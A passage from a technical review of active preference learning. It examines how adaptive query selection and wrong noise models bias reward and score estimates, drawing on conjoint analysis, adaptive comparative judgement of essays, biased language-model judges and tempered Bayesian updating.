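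Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, ran such a replay for a market-research method called adaptive conjoint analysis. The software shows someone two versions of a product, such as laptop bags with different features, and asks them to rate numerically how much they prefer one to the other. It then picks another pair that the person is predicted to value about equally, much like the rule that prefers close calls. They simulated 1,000 people who each answered 20 questions about ten features worth 10, 20 and so on up to 100. On average, the estimates were too high for every feature. The estimate was 11.8 for the feature worth 10 and 111.6 for the one worth 100, so the overestimate was proportionally larger for smaller values.

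They explain the bias with an example of two features. To put numbers on it, suppose the features are worth 20 and 15, and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The first question asks for the difference between the two, and the second asks for the value of whichever feature now looks smaller. If an error in the first answer made a feature look too small, the learner corrects that feature's value by measuring it directly, but then adds the exaggerated difference to get the value of the other feature. On average, both estimates come out 7.7 too high. If the person answers the first question again and the learner uses the new answer instead, the bias disappears, because the new error didn't affect the choice of the second question.

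The table shows the full replay, in which people's true values also varied. The figures are from *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004). The second column gives the average error in the estimates for individuals, whose true values averaged 54.6. The third gives the error when a single regression pools everyone's answers.

| Same questions, with | Bias in individual estimates | Bias in pooled estimates |
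|---|---|---|
| Original people and original errors | 6.3 | −41% |
| Original people and fresh errors | −0.5 | −42% |
| Different people and original errors | 6.9 | 2% |
| Different people and fresh errors | 0.1 | 1% |

When the same people answer the same list of questions with fresh errors, the bias in the individual estimates disappears, so it came from the software reacting to the original errors. The pooled estimates remain biased because the software asks each person mostly about features that person values less, which overrepresents low values in the pooled regression. Only giving the list to different people removes this link between the questions and the person's values.

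*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* responds to Hauser and Toubia by arguing from the likelihood principle that, once the data are collected, the adaptive choice of questions can be ignored in estimation. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to logit choice models, of which the Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case. Their estimates were consistent if the first questions did not depend on the person's preferences and the analysis used all the data, but inconsistent if some of the data were discarded.

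Both sides can be right, because an estimate can be too high on average for a person with fixed values even when the posterior is correct, as with the learner that stops at the first yes. Hauser and Toubia's simulations also violated the condition that the estimate use all the data. The software chose questions using people's initial ratings of each feature, but the estimates left those ratings out. That omission cannot explain the bias for individuals, because errors in the initial ratings were unrelated to errors in the later answers. It may well explain why Hauser and Toubia's Bayesian estimate of the population averages came out too low.

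When people make choices instead of giving ratings, adapting the questions to their earlier answers seems to have little effect if the model is correct. Hauser and Toubia simulated 200 people who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, and found no significant difference in error between adaptive questions and a fixed design. The effect should also fade in the long run. In a simulated recommender system, Danaf and colleagues found that the bias fell as each person made more choices, even when the first menus already depended on the person's preferences. In Hauser and Toubia's rating task, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off.

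Hauser and Toubia's simulated people answered as the fitted model assumed, so their replay isolates the effect of choosing queries in reaction to earlier answers when the model is correct. The linear simulations by Sloman and colleagues isolate the effect of the mix of queries when the model is wrong. The missing experiment is a replay of Bradley–Terry queries under a wrong noise model. Its long-run result is predictable when the set of queries is finite, because the posterior then depends only on the mix. In the three-option example, collecting fresh answers to a fixed list of the 12,300 queries chosen by the rule that prefers close calls would lead to essentially the same wrong prediction for A over C. Reacting to answers matters in the long run only because it determines the mix. Where early answers can lead to different mixes, an experimenter should replay many runs, because each replay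 has the same mix as the run it copies.

The answer is harder to predict over a few dozen queries, which is the length of most sessions with real people. In the replay, a learner that sees the list of queries from an adaptive run but not the original answers has a posterior that is no longer calibrated over the population. The same thing happened to the learner whose team deleted the warm-up answer. The comparison is still fair if the experimenter fixes the person's true reward and measures prediction error. Real people may also remember a question and repeat their earlier answer, including any mistake, so their answers in the replay may not be fresh.

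## Evidence from comparisons by people and language models

Experimenters cannot directly observe a real person's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people to state their rewards does not solve this, because the experimenter must then make assumptions about how people report them. Researchers therefore often simulate the people. Ghosal and colleagues instead told their seven participants which reward to act on. Others score the learner on held-out judgments, which tests its predictions but not whether it has correctly inferred what people want.

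### The cost of assuming a Boltzmann-rational person

Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong noise model worsens reward inference when nobody selects the data. They simulated people with systematic biases by changing one part at a time of the equation that an ideal planner solves. One change makes the person short-sighted, another makes them optimistic, and another makes them overestimate their control over chance events. Each simulated person moved through random environments with ten states, and an exact Bayesian learner tried to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had.

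The score was the posterior's log loss on the true reward, which is sensitive to calibration because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A uniform distribution over 64 rewards scores 4.16 nats. Learners that knew the person's bias did much better than learners that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 10. In some cases the Boltzmann learner did worse than its prior, so it would have scored better by ignoring the person's behaviour.

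In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one farther away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another also did better.

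Some biases even made people's rewards easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 from uniform guessing. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, and the loss fell to 0.690.

This evidence all comes from simulated people giving demonstrations. It shows that a wrong noise model can make reward inference much less accurate, even before a selection rule makes it worse.

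### Active reward learning

Merker and colleagues tested a robot that chooses its own questions after a person has demonstrated a task badly. The person neglects some features, so the posterior from the demonstrations is misleading about them. An ordinary active learner starts from that posterior and wastes its early questions correcting it. Their learner instead replaces the posterior for the neglected features with a flat prior. In simulation, it beat ordinary active learning by up to 30.8% when it could ask only a few questions.

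The learner can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. In a study with real users, the flat prior and these explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward, and each made the other more effective.

The explanations add the assumption that users ignore every feature except the one they are asked about, since the noise model sets β to zero for the others. The simulated users in these experiments did as the robot asked. Suppose a real user with weights of 0.6 on distance from the laptop and 0.8 on distance from the person is told to think only about the person but still considers the laptop. Route A scores 1 higher on distance from the person and 2 lower on distance from the laptop, so the user picks it only 40% of the time. The learner attributes every answer to the person's distance and infers a weight of −0.4, as if the user wanted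 the robot closer to people. The learner also has no reason to avoid such a question, since its model treats the laptop as irrelevant.

The results for chatbots are also encouraging, but they measure something narrower than calibration. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* for asking about pairs of responses that are nearly tied. They aim to predict the right winner for every pair, so they need no more answers about a pair once its winner is clear, even if the size of the gap is still uncertain. On real preference datasets, their methods needed fewer labels than existing methods to train an accurate reward model. Their theory assumes that the noise model is correct.

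Accuracy at predicting winners would miss some of the harm from query selection. In the three-option example, the rule that favors close comparisons makes the learner greatly overestimate the probability that the person will choose A over C. The learner still predicts the right winner for all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100%.

In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) ask clinicians which of two sets of symptoms and side effects is better. Their rule picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about which treatment suits the target patients. On partly synthetic data from a Parkinson's disease cohort with 13 outcomes, it produced better estimates and treatment decisions than other rules with the same number of questions. The evaluation again measured errors and decision quality.

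### Inflated reliability in adaptive comparative judgement

Schools and exam boards have more experience with real judges. In adaptive comparative judgement, teachers pick the better of two pieces of work, while software fits a score to each piece and chooses the next pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, covering fewer than 6% of the possible pairs. After four opening rounds that matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, the software looked for pairs whose scores differed by 0.67, which gives the stronger portfolio odds of two to one of winning.

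The field's usual measure of quality is scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

In the trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and an average error of about 0.67, so the reliability was 0.95. Reliability depends heavily on the spread of the scores. With the same errors and half the standard deviation, it would have been 0.80.

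Adaptive pairing can exaggerate differences in estimated quality. Suppose 100 essays are equally good, so every judgment is a coin toss. Judges first compare each essay three times with one partner. The essay that comes out ahead wins 75% of these comparisons on average, which looks like a quality gap of 1.1 in log-odds. The software then matches winners with winners and losers with losers for another 17 comparisons each. None of these later comparisons can correct the gap between the two groups.

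The scores have a variance of about 0.5. A formula that counts only each essay's own comparisons, and treats its opponents' scores as known, gives a squared error of about 0.2. The calculated reliability is therefore about 0.6, even though the essays do not differ at all. With random pairs throughout, winners would keep meeting losers and beating them only about half the time, and the reliability would be close to zero.

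The proof that selection is ignorable still holds here, because the full likelihood contains the evidence that the essays are equal. If judges favored one essay in each pair by 1.1, about 44% of the opening contests would end 3–0. Only 25% do when judges choose at random, and a Bayesian who estimates the spread of quality along with the scores would take that into account. The inflation comes from treating the fitted scores and their simple error bars as if they captured all the uncertainty.

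Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, drew attention to the problem in 2015. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* summarises his simulations, which produced reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

He and a colleague, Vitello, then tested the effect on real judges. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the design, in which two separate sets of examiners judged the same 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. One set judged adaptively chosen pairs and the other judged random pairs. The adaptive pairs gave a reliability of 0.97. They measured how far the adaptive scale had stretched by comparing every essay in a subset with every other, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 0.84. The random pairs gave 0.72.

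Adaptive pairing still looks more reliable on the corrected figures, but the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with external variables. It is therefore unclear whether the extra reliability made the scores more accurate.

Kimbell reports another warning sign from the International Baccalaureate, where two teams of judges ranked the same essays. The reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.64. Two equally reliable measurements of the same quality should correlate at about their reliability, and in two studies of mathematics work they nearly did, at 0.86 and 0.87 for reliabilities of around 0.9. The reliability for the essays may have been inflated, or the two teams may have valued different things. A reliability calculated from one team's judgments is not enough to decide between these explanations.

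### How the field responded

Rangel-Smith and Lynch, researchers at the company behind the original software, looked for the source of the bias in the old reliability figures and changed the algorithm. According to Kimbell, they simulated 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds of judging, repeating each setting 40 times. Reliability was inflated in roughly the first ten rounds under every setting, and adaptive pairing made the inflation worse when judges were inconsistent. With expert judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

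They recommended pairing works whose scores differ by at least 1.5 to 2.5, and trusting the reliability figure only from round 15 for a gap of 1.5 or round 12 for a gap of 2.5. In a 2020 discussion with Kimbell, Bramley agreed, based on simulated judges, that a gap of 1.5 with at least 15 rounds should remove the inflation. He also thought 1.9 was a realistic standard deviation for the true scores.

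Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing is still worth the trouble. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough answer, assuming the fitted gaps are correct. The table shows how much information a single comparison gives relative to an even match.

| Pairs | Chance that the stronger work wins | Information, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.67 (original software) | 66% | 90% |
| Gap of 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
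| Gap of 2.5 | 92% | 28% |
| Random pairs, true scores with a standard deviation of 1.9 | Varies | 50% |

At a gap of 1.5, each comparison is worth only about a fifth more than a random one, and at 2.5 it is worth less. Most of the original advantage came from the close matches that the new rule avoids.

Kimbell argues that software can adjust the degree of adaptivity, so designers need not choose between full adaptivity and none. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), however, argues that adaptive schedules can greatly increase the bias in the scores, that current penalty methods do not correct this bias, and that it may also change the order of the items. No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive schedule.

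There is also evidence in favor of the reliability statistic. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) found in simulations that the statistic can be useful even when it is based on an overestimated spread, but recommended 41 comparisons per item, far more than the usual guideline. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 101 datasets which found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough and that the statistic is a good proxy for agreement between judges.

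Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the posterior:

posterior separation reliability = 1 − (average posterior variance) / (variance of the posterior means)

If the noise model and prior are right, the formula underestimates the squared correlation between the posterior means and the true scores. With a prior variance of 1 and a posterior variance of 0.2, the posterior means have a variance of about 0.8, and the formula gives 0.75 when the squared correlation is 0.8. In simulations, the new measure rose as the rankings became more accurate. Like any figure computed from the posterior alone, it can mislead if the noise model is wrong.

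### Coin-toss answers

The same simulations contain the best evidence that a wrong noise model can be harmless. Jayasinghe and colleagues generated 10 essays whose true marks had a spread of 15, and gave the learner 100 comparisons. They replaced a share of the answers with coin tosses without telling the learner, and ran each setting 50 times. They scored each final ranking by the share of the 45 pairs it put in the wrong order.

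When every answer was a coin toss, the median score was 0.53, about what guessing would give. With no coin tosses it was 0.044, or two pairs out of 45, and with 30% coin tosses it was about the same.

That result is for moderate noise and the rule that picks the comparison whose outcome is hardest to predict. The table also covers the rule designed to spread the scores apart.

| Noise in each essay's performance (standard deviation) | Rule | Median score, no coin tosses | Coin tosses tolerated for a score of 0.10 or less | Coin tosses tolerated for 0.05 or less |
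|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Hardest to predict | 0.00 | 50% | 40% |
| 1.25 | Spread the scores | 0.00 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | Hardest to predict | 0.04 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | Spread the scores | 0.04 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | Hardest to predict | 0.09 | 20% | Not reached |
| 10 | Spread the scores | 0.07 | 0% | Not reached |

Jayasinghe and colleagues consider a noise level of 5 the most realistic. This gives the essays a standard deviation of about 3.6 in log-odds, so judges would find most pairs easy to compare. A noise level of 10 gives about 1.8, close to the 1.9 that Bramley considers realistic. If Bramley is right, the bottom rows of the table are the relevant ones, and they leave much less room for bad answers.

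When a judge decides some comparisons by coin toss, each essay's chance of winning moves towards one half but never past it, so the better essay in each pair still wins more often than not. If 30% of comparisons are coin tosses, an essay that would otherwise win 99% of the time wins 84%. Systematic errors, such as a preference for neat handwriting, can make the worse essay win more often.

Coin tosses can still make a ranking wrong if the learner asks about too few pairs. Suppose essays W, X, Y and Z have true scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the judges compare only W with X, X with Y, and W with Z. Coin tosses cap any essay's success rate at 85%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.73, so Z appears to be only 1.73 better than W. X appears to be 1.64 better than W, and Y 1.64 better than X. The learner therefore puts Y 3.28 above W and ranks it above Z.

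The rule that selects close comparisons does well here. It next selects X and Z, whose fitted scores differ by only 0.1, and then Y and Z, where the answers favor Z. Such a rule can expose or hide a wrong noise model, depending on the kind of error. For the three-option person, it avoided the only pair that could have revealed the problem.

The experiment scored only the ranking, and it did not compare the two rules with choosing pairs at random under coin tosses. In the experiments without coin tosses, choosing the pair whose outcome was hardest to predict ranked the essays better than choosing pairs at random when noise was no more than moderate.

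Jayasinghe and colleagues also compared the learner's probabilities for each essay's rank with a target distribution and found a close match. The target describes how the ranks would vary if the essays' noisy performances were drawn again. A learner with unlimited answers would correctly become certain that an essay worth 66 is better than one worth 65, and would then match this target less well, so a close match is not evidence that the learner's confidence is justified.

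### Biased language-model judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model to judge which of two responses is better, because its answers cost much less than a person's. The goal is still to learn what people prefer, so the judge is wrong wherever it disagrees with them. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting queries can stop the judge's errors from cancelling out.

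Let δ be the judge's probability of picking the first response minus the probability that people pick it, and let x be the first response's value on some feature minus the second's. If the learner treats the judge's answers as human, the pull on the fitted reward is the average of δ times x over the queries asked. This average may be zero on ordinary queries, but a selection rule changes how often each kind of query appears, which generally changes the average.

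In the following example, the pairs have a single feature, people's true weight on it is 1, and half of the ordinary queries are close and the other half are clear.

| Kind of pair | Lead of the better response | People pick it | Judge picks it | Error × lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.5 | 62% | 74% | +0.06 |
| Clear | 2 | 88% | 85% | −0.06 |

The errors cancel on ordinary queries, and the learner fits a weight of exactly 1. It fits 2.12 if it asks only about close pairs and 0.87 if it asks only about clear ones.

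A language model judge that matches people's choices on ordinary pairs can still be biased on the pairs a learner selects. Suppose the judge gives the first response a 75% chance of being preferred in a set of ordinary pairs, but people choose it 65% of the time in half of them and 85% of the time in the other half. The judge is calibrated across the whole set, but if the learner mostly selects pairs from one half, the judge's probabilities will be consistently too high or consistently too low.

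Du and colleagues therefore estimate the judge's bias together with the human reward. In their model, the judge's log-odds equal the human log-odds plus a weighted sum of features that describe the bias. A small sample of human labels helps to tell the two apart. With a single reward weight and a single bias weight, the information left about the reward after allowing for the bias is

A − C²/D

where A is the information about the reward if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias if the reward were known, and C measures how much the two overlap. Suppose the judge may have a slight taste for long responses, and the better response is also the longer one in 80% of the selected pairs. If each lead is either +1 or −1, C is 0.6 times A and D equals A, so 64% of the information remains. If the better response is the longer one in 95% of pairs, only 19% remains. The learner cannot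 tell whether the judge likes these responses for their quality or their length.

Their selection rule, called nuisance-adjusted optimal design, maximises this remaining information and gives more weight to the parts of the reward that affect how a language model trained on it would behave. The rule picks the whole batch before any new answers arrive, so the selection is not adaptive.

They tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' responses. Seventeen language models served as judges. The learner received between 32 and 512 human labels and between 256 and 1,024 judge labels. The results are averages over 15 combinations of these label counts and 15 random splits of the data. The rules in the lower five rows of the table all estimate the reward in the same way and differ only in how they choose pairs.

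| How the learner chose pairs | Regret (thousandths) | Log loss on unseen human votes | Human winner predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 0.6752 | 57.8% |
| At random | 4.88 | 0.6727 | 58.2% |
| Hardest outcome to predict | 13.42 | 0.6784 | 57.1% |
| Smallest overall volume of uncertainty | 2.45 | 0.6703 | 58.2% |
| Information about the reward, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 0.6705 | 58.2% |
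| Information about the reward, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 0.6699 | 58.3% |

Regret measures how far a chatbot steered by the learned reward would depart from one steered by a reference reward. A selection rule that allowed for judge bias cut regret by 29% compared with the corresponding rule that ignored bias, and by 59% compared with choosing pairs at random. Choosing the pairs whose outcomes were hardest to predict was worse than collecting no new labels.

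That last result fits the worry that close comparisons expose the judge's errors, but it does not establish it. Nearly tied responses often have similar features, so each answer gives little information about the weights, and the estimate may just have been noisy. Du and colleagues showed mathematically that close comparisons expose judge errors, but they did not measure this effect on the Arena data. Two of the rules that ignored judge bias when choosing pairs still had about half the regret of random selection, so on this evidence informative queries did more good than harm.

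The reference reward is also a Bradley–Terry model, fitted to other human votes. If people's votes do not follow that model, the regret is measured against a best-fitting reward that may be wrong. Evaluating on unseen human votes avoids this problem, but the rules perform similarly there, with a log loss of 0.6727 for random pairs and 0.6699 for the best rule, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. Log loss tests the learner's predicted probabilities, but Du and colleagues do not report whether the learner's uncertainty about the reward was calibrated.

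Correcting for bias also requires a good description of the bias, which the learner has to get from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have answered. The expected regret is then approximately

Φ/n + C/m

where n is the number of new judge labels, m is the number of earlier comparisons, and Φ and C are constants that depend on the selected pairs. New labels shrink only the first term. In one of their simulated examples, Φ is 1.02 and C is 0.255, so a learner with a quarter as many earlier comparisons as new labels has twice the regret of one that knows the form of the bias.

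The rule that allows for judge bias can be more sensitive to this error than the rule that ignores bias. In a simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, the rule that allows for bias did worse than the other when there were few earlier comparisons, about as well when there were about as many as new judge labels, and better when there were twice as many.

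## Bayesian responses to a wrong noise model

A designer who suspects that the noise model is wrong can replace it with a richer one, which may be correct. Tempering, which gives each answer less weight, can make the posterior's width reflect the actual uncertainty, but it does not change the best-fitting reward. Choosing different queries can move the best-fitting reward closer to the one that best predicts answers to the target queries. A small set of random queries can show whether any of these changes is needed.

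### Learning β along with the reward

The simplest richer model treats β as unknown. Suppose one of two options, A and B, is better by one unit, the person's true β is 1, and the learner gives equal prior probability to β being 1 or 5. After the person picks A once, the learner is 86% sure that A is better, compared with 99.3% for a learner that fixes β at 5 and 73% for one that knows the true β. After three picks of A and two of B, it is 99.9% sure that β is 1, because two contrary answers in five are almost impossible at a β of 5. It is then 73% sure that A is better, the same as a learner that knows the true β.

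Learning β works only if something fixes the scale of the reward, such as requiring the weight vector to have length 1. With the scale fixed, learning β makes the model correct again for the person with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A learner with β fixed at 5 had inferred that this person cared almost only about distance from people.

The queries that are best for learning preferences are poor for learning β. When two options nearly tie, the person picks each about half the time whatever β is. If the reward gap is known, an answer is most informative about β when the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022), which studies experiments that relate a person's performance to the intensity of a stimulus, found that adaptive selection biases the estimated slope, the counterpart of β, in small samples. The bias disappears as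 the sample grows. Reducing it takes extra answers, so adaptive selection saves fewer answers overall.

### Slips and differences between people

A lapse is an error that has nothing to do with how hard the choice is. If the person presses the wrong button with probability λ, the noise model becomes

P(A) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

*Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017), a study of visual perception, measured lapse rates of 0.9%, 1.8% and 3.4% in three observers. Rates this low can bias reward inference. Suppose someone with a true weight of 1 slips 3% of the time, and the learner asks equally often about leads of 1 and 5. A Bradley–Terry learner that ignores lapses fits a weight of 0.72, because it can explain the rare mistakes on easy questions only by assuming the person cares less. In the perception study, however, fitting separate lapse rates did not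 significantly change the main estimates.

A lapse rate also limits the damage from a single mistake. If a candidate reward gives A a lead of 6, the probability of picking B is 1 in 404 under the Bradley–Terry model. A λ of 2% raises that to about 1 in 45, so one mistake cannot rule out the correct reward.

An unknown λ also gives the learner a reason to ask easy questions. In the coffee task, asking the person to choose between two routes had almost no expected information gain when one route was better by 5 on both features. If the learner assigns equal probability to λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, the expected gain from the same question is about 0.04 bits.

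The lapse rate λ and β can both change with circumstances. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models people for whom attention takes effort, and predicts that higher stakes reduce lapses and make choices more sensitive to the difference between the options. A designer who measures β and λ in a practice session may therefore get the wrong values for decisions that matter more.

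Simulated teachers illustrate how many departures a noise model may need to cover. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a set of them from B-Pref, a benchmark for preference learning. In the harsher of its two settings, the teachers have a β of 0.5, give wrong labels 20% of the time, skip 25% of the time, judge short-sightedly and can declare ties. They skip at random, so their skips lack the information that people give by skipping close calls.

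When several people answer, a designer can give each person a separate scale. *PEBS* (2026) does this with partial pooling, which estimates each rater's scale but pulls it towards the group's. The method needs stable rater identifiers, without which the data may not contain the necessary information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise answers from people with different preferences cannot identify how those preferences are distributed, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

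### When no reward function fits

Another way to enrich the model is to use a more flexible reward function. In simulations of a robot learning a person's preferences, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process under the same active querying. The linear model stopped improving with its preference error still above 10%, while the Gaussian process continued to improve.

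No reward function, however flexible, can fit the three-option person's choices while β is fixed, because their log-odds for A over C are not the sum of those for A over B and B over C. The noise model has to change, for instance by letting β fall when two options are very different. If the reward gaps are 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 2 for A against C, and β is a quarter of its usual value for A against C, the model fits all three pairs exactly.

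The learner does not need to be confident in this explanation beforehand. Suppose it has asked about each neighbouring pair 100 times, has never asked about A and C, and assigns 10% probability to β being a quarter of its usual value for that pair. A question about A and C then has an expected information gain of about 0.02 nats, roughly four times that of another question about neighbours. A learner that maximises expected information gain asks about A and C and finds the error, while a rule that selects close calls still does not ask about them.

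The designer had to anticipate this particular error. A learner whose richer model includes only lapses would fit the neighbouring pairs easily and would again have little reason to query A and C.

### Estimating the preference probabilities first

A designer can estimate each preference probability directly instead of guessing how the noise model is wrong. If the Bradley–Terry model was right, this takes more answers, because that model uses every comparison to inform every pair. With K options of similar quality and every pair compared equally often, estimating each pair separately takes K/2 times as many answers to reach the same precision, or ten times as many for 20 options.

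In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) propose ranking language models by first estimating preference probabilities with any machine-learning method. They then choose the scores whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the estimated log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this projection gives its scores. If the model is wrong, the scores still have a definite meaning that does not depend on how often each pair was compared.

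For the three-option person, the projection has gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, even if the learner compared neighbours a hundred times as often as A and C. This restores a better limit, but the scores still don't predict well, because they imply that the person picks A over C 73% of the time instead of 62%. Only the separately estimated probabilities give the accurate figure.

Errors in the estimated probabilities would bias the scores, so Frauen and colleagues add a correction:

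estimate = average of [F(μ) + Σ (S/π) × J × (y − μ)]

Here μ is the estimated probability for a pair, F turns the probabilities into scores, y is the actual answer, S is 1 if the pair was compared and 0 otherwise, π is the probability of selecting the pair, and J measures how strongly that pair affects the scores. Dividing by π works as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

In simulations with 3,000 samples, the correction cut the error in the projected scores from 0.22 to 0.08. The 95% intervals contained the true scores 90% of the time with the correction and 5% without it. The method is frequentist, but it improves the value the estimates converge to and gives intervals whose width better reflects the actual uncertainty.

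When the Bradley–Terry model was correct, the estimator was less accurate than a version that assumed that model, but it was more accurate when the model was wrong. The method requires every π to be above zero, and Frauen and colleagues warn that very small values make the estimates unstable. They also derive an optimal rule for choosing which pairs to label. Its error for the projected scores was 2.86, against 2.97 for random selection, with margins of error of about 0.6, so the simulation does not show a clear advantage.

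The theory assumes independent samples, but an adaptive learner's selection probabilities depend on earlier answers. The method also seems better suited to leaderboards than to learning one person's preferences. The study's real dataset had 32,980 prompts for 20 language models, while a person teaching a robot may answer 30 questions about routes that never repeat.

### Tempering the posterior

If the designer cannot improve the model, the learner can trust it less. Generalised Bayesian updating replaces the likelihood with a loss function, which measures how badly each candidate reward fits the answers:

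posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−ω × loss(w))

The number ω is called the learning rate. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the formula becomes prior(w) × L(w)^ω, which is a tempered posterior. An ω of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and an ω of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. The selection terms still do not depend on w when raised to the power ω, so they still cancel.

For a fixed set of queries, N answers now carry the weight of ωN answers. The ratio between the posteriors of two candidates becomes

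[prior(w) / prior(w′)] × exp(−ωN × [D(w) − D(w′)])

where D is the average divergence from the true answers. Multiplying D by ω does not move its minimum. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* makes the same point for any loss function, as the posterior is about the parameter that minimises the expected loss. In large samples, tempering multiplies the posterior variance by 1/ω and leaves its centre alone.

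An ω of 1/3 is the right correction for the person who repeats their last answer half the time, because repeats triple the variance of the estimate. The 95% interval then contains the true weight 95% of the time instead of 74%. With two or more weights, a single ω may not be enough. For example, if there are two weights and the person repeats answers only about the laptop, an ω of 1/3 gives the right interval width for the laptop weight but makes the interval for the other weight 1.7 times too wide.

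Tempering helps little with the person who favors the first option on the screen. Their true weight is 1, but queries about nearly identical routes lead the learner to estimate 2. With ω = 1/4, a typical 95% interval after 6,400 answers runs from 1.01 to 2.99, just missing the true weight. After 64,000 answers, it runs from 1.69 to 2.31. To cover the true weight, the learner would have to keep lowering ω as answers came in, and would then never learn much.

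### Choosing the learning rate

Someone who knew how the model was wrong could often work out the right ω. In the example with one pair and an assumed β of 5, setting ω to 0.2 makes the learner 73% sure after one answer, which is correct, but finding that ω requires knowing the true β.

Statisticians have proposed several ways to choose ω from data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests them on several kinds of wrong model. The method that tended to give the best coverage adjusts ω until the posterior's intervals contain the best-fitting value as often as they should in resampled data. In some examples the model was too wrong for any method to work. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) notes that the resampling method needs a lot of computation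 even in simple problems, because it refits the model many times for each value of ω.

A more direct approach, picking the ω that best predicts held-out answers, gives little guidance when there are many answers. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof that, as the data grow, a tempered posterior's predictions approach those of the maximum-likelihood estimate for any bounded ω. Even then, ω still determines how confident the learner is about the reward. Researchers were still proposing new methods for choosing ω in 2026, such as the one in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026).

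A further problem for a query learner is that it needs ω before it has any answers. According to Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, very few methods address this case.

### The Gibbs expected information gain

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski extend generalised updating to the choice of queries. Their Gibbs expected information gain makes two changes to the ordinary kind. It measures how far each possible answer would move the tempered (or otherwise generalised) posterior, and it weights the answers by the same loss function instead of by their predicted probabilities. With a tempered likelihood, the weight of an answer y to a query q is proportional to

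Σ prior(w) × P(y | q, w)^ω

At the start of the coffee task, an ω of 0.5 reduces the value of the even trade-off from 0.32 to 0.11 bits and that of the lopsided trade-off from 0.28 to 0.10 bits. The even trade-off is still worth more, so the learner would ask the same first question.

The weighting can matter more later. In the version of the three-option example where the neighbouring pairs have log-odds of 1.5, a learner that maximises ordinary expected information gain eventually stops asking about A and C, and predicts that the person will pick A with probability 0.95. Tempering the update alone does not change this, because it widens every variance by the same factor. With the Gibbs version and an ω of 0.6, the learner asks about A and C in about 36% of its queries, and the prediction falls to 0.77, closer to the true value of 0.62.

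This improvement in the limit comes from the queries. Raising probabilities to a power below 1 gives unlikely answers more weight in the learner's planning, and C would be the most informative answer. The effect can also go too far. With an ω of 0.2, a learner that is equally uncertain about every gap prefers a query whose answer it expects to predict correctly about 93% of the time.

Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four design problems. In one, a preference task, a simulated person made ten comparisons between two baskets of goods on a sliding scale. In the outlier condition, 40% of the ratings were too low. In the wrong-noise condition, the true noise was four or ten times as large as the model assumed. The table gives the prediction error for ω = 0.6, averaged over 50 runs.

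| Choice of queries, and update | Correct model | Outliers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain, ordinary update | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Gibbs information gain, tempered update | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random queries, tempered update | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Ordinary information gain, tempered update | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |

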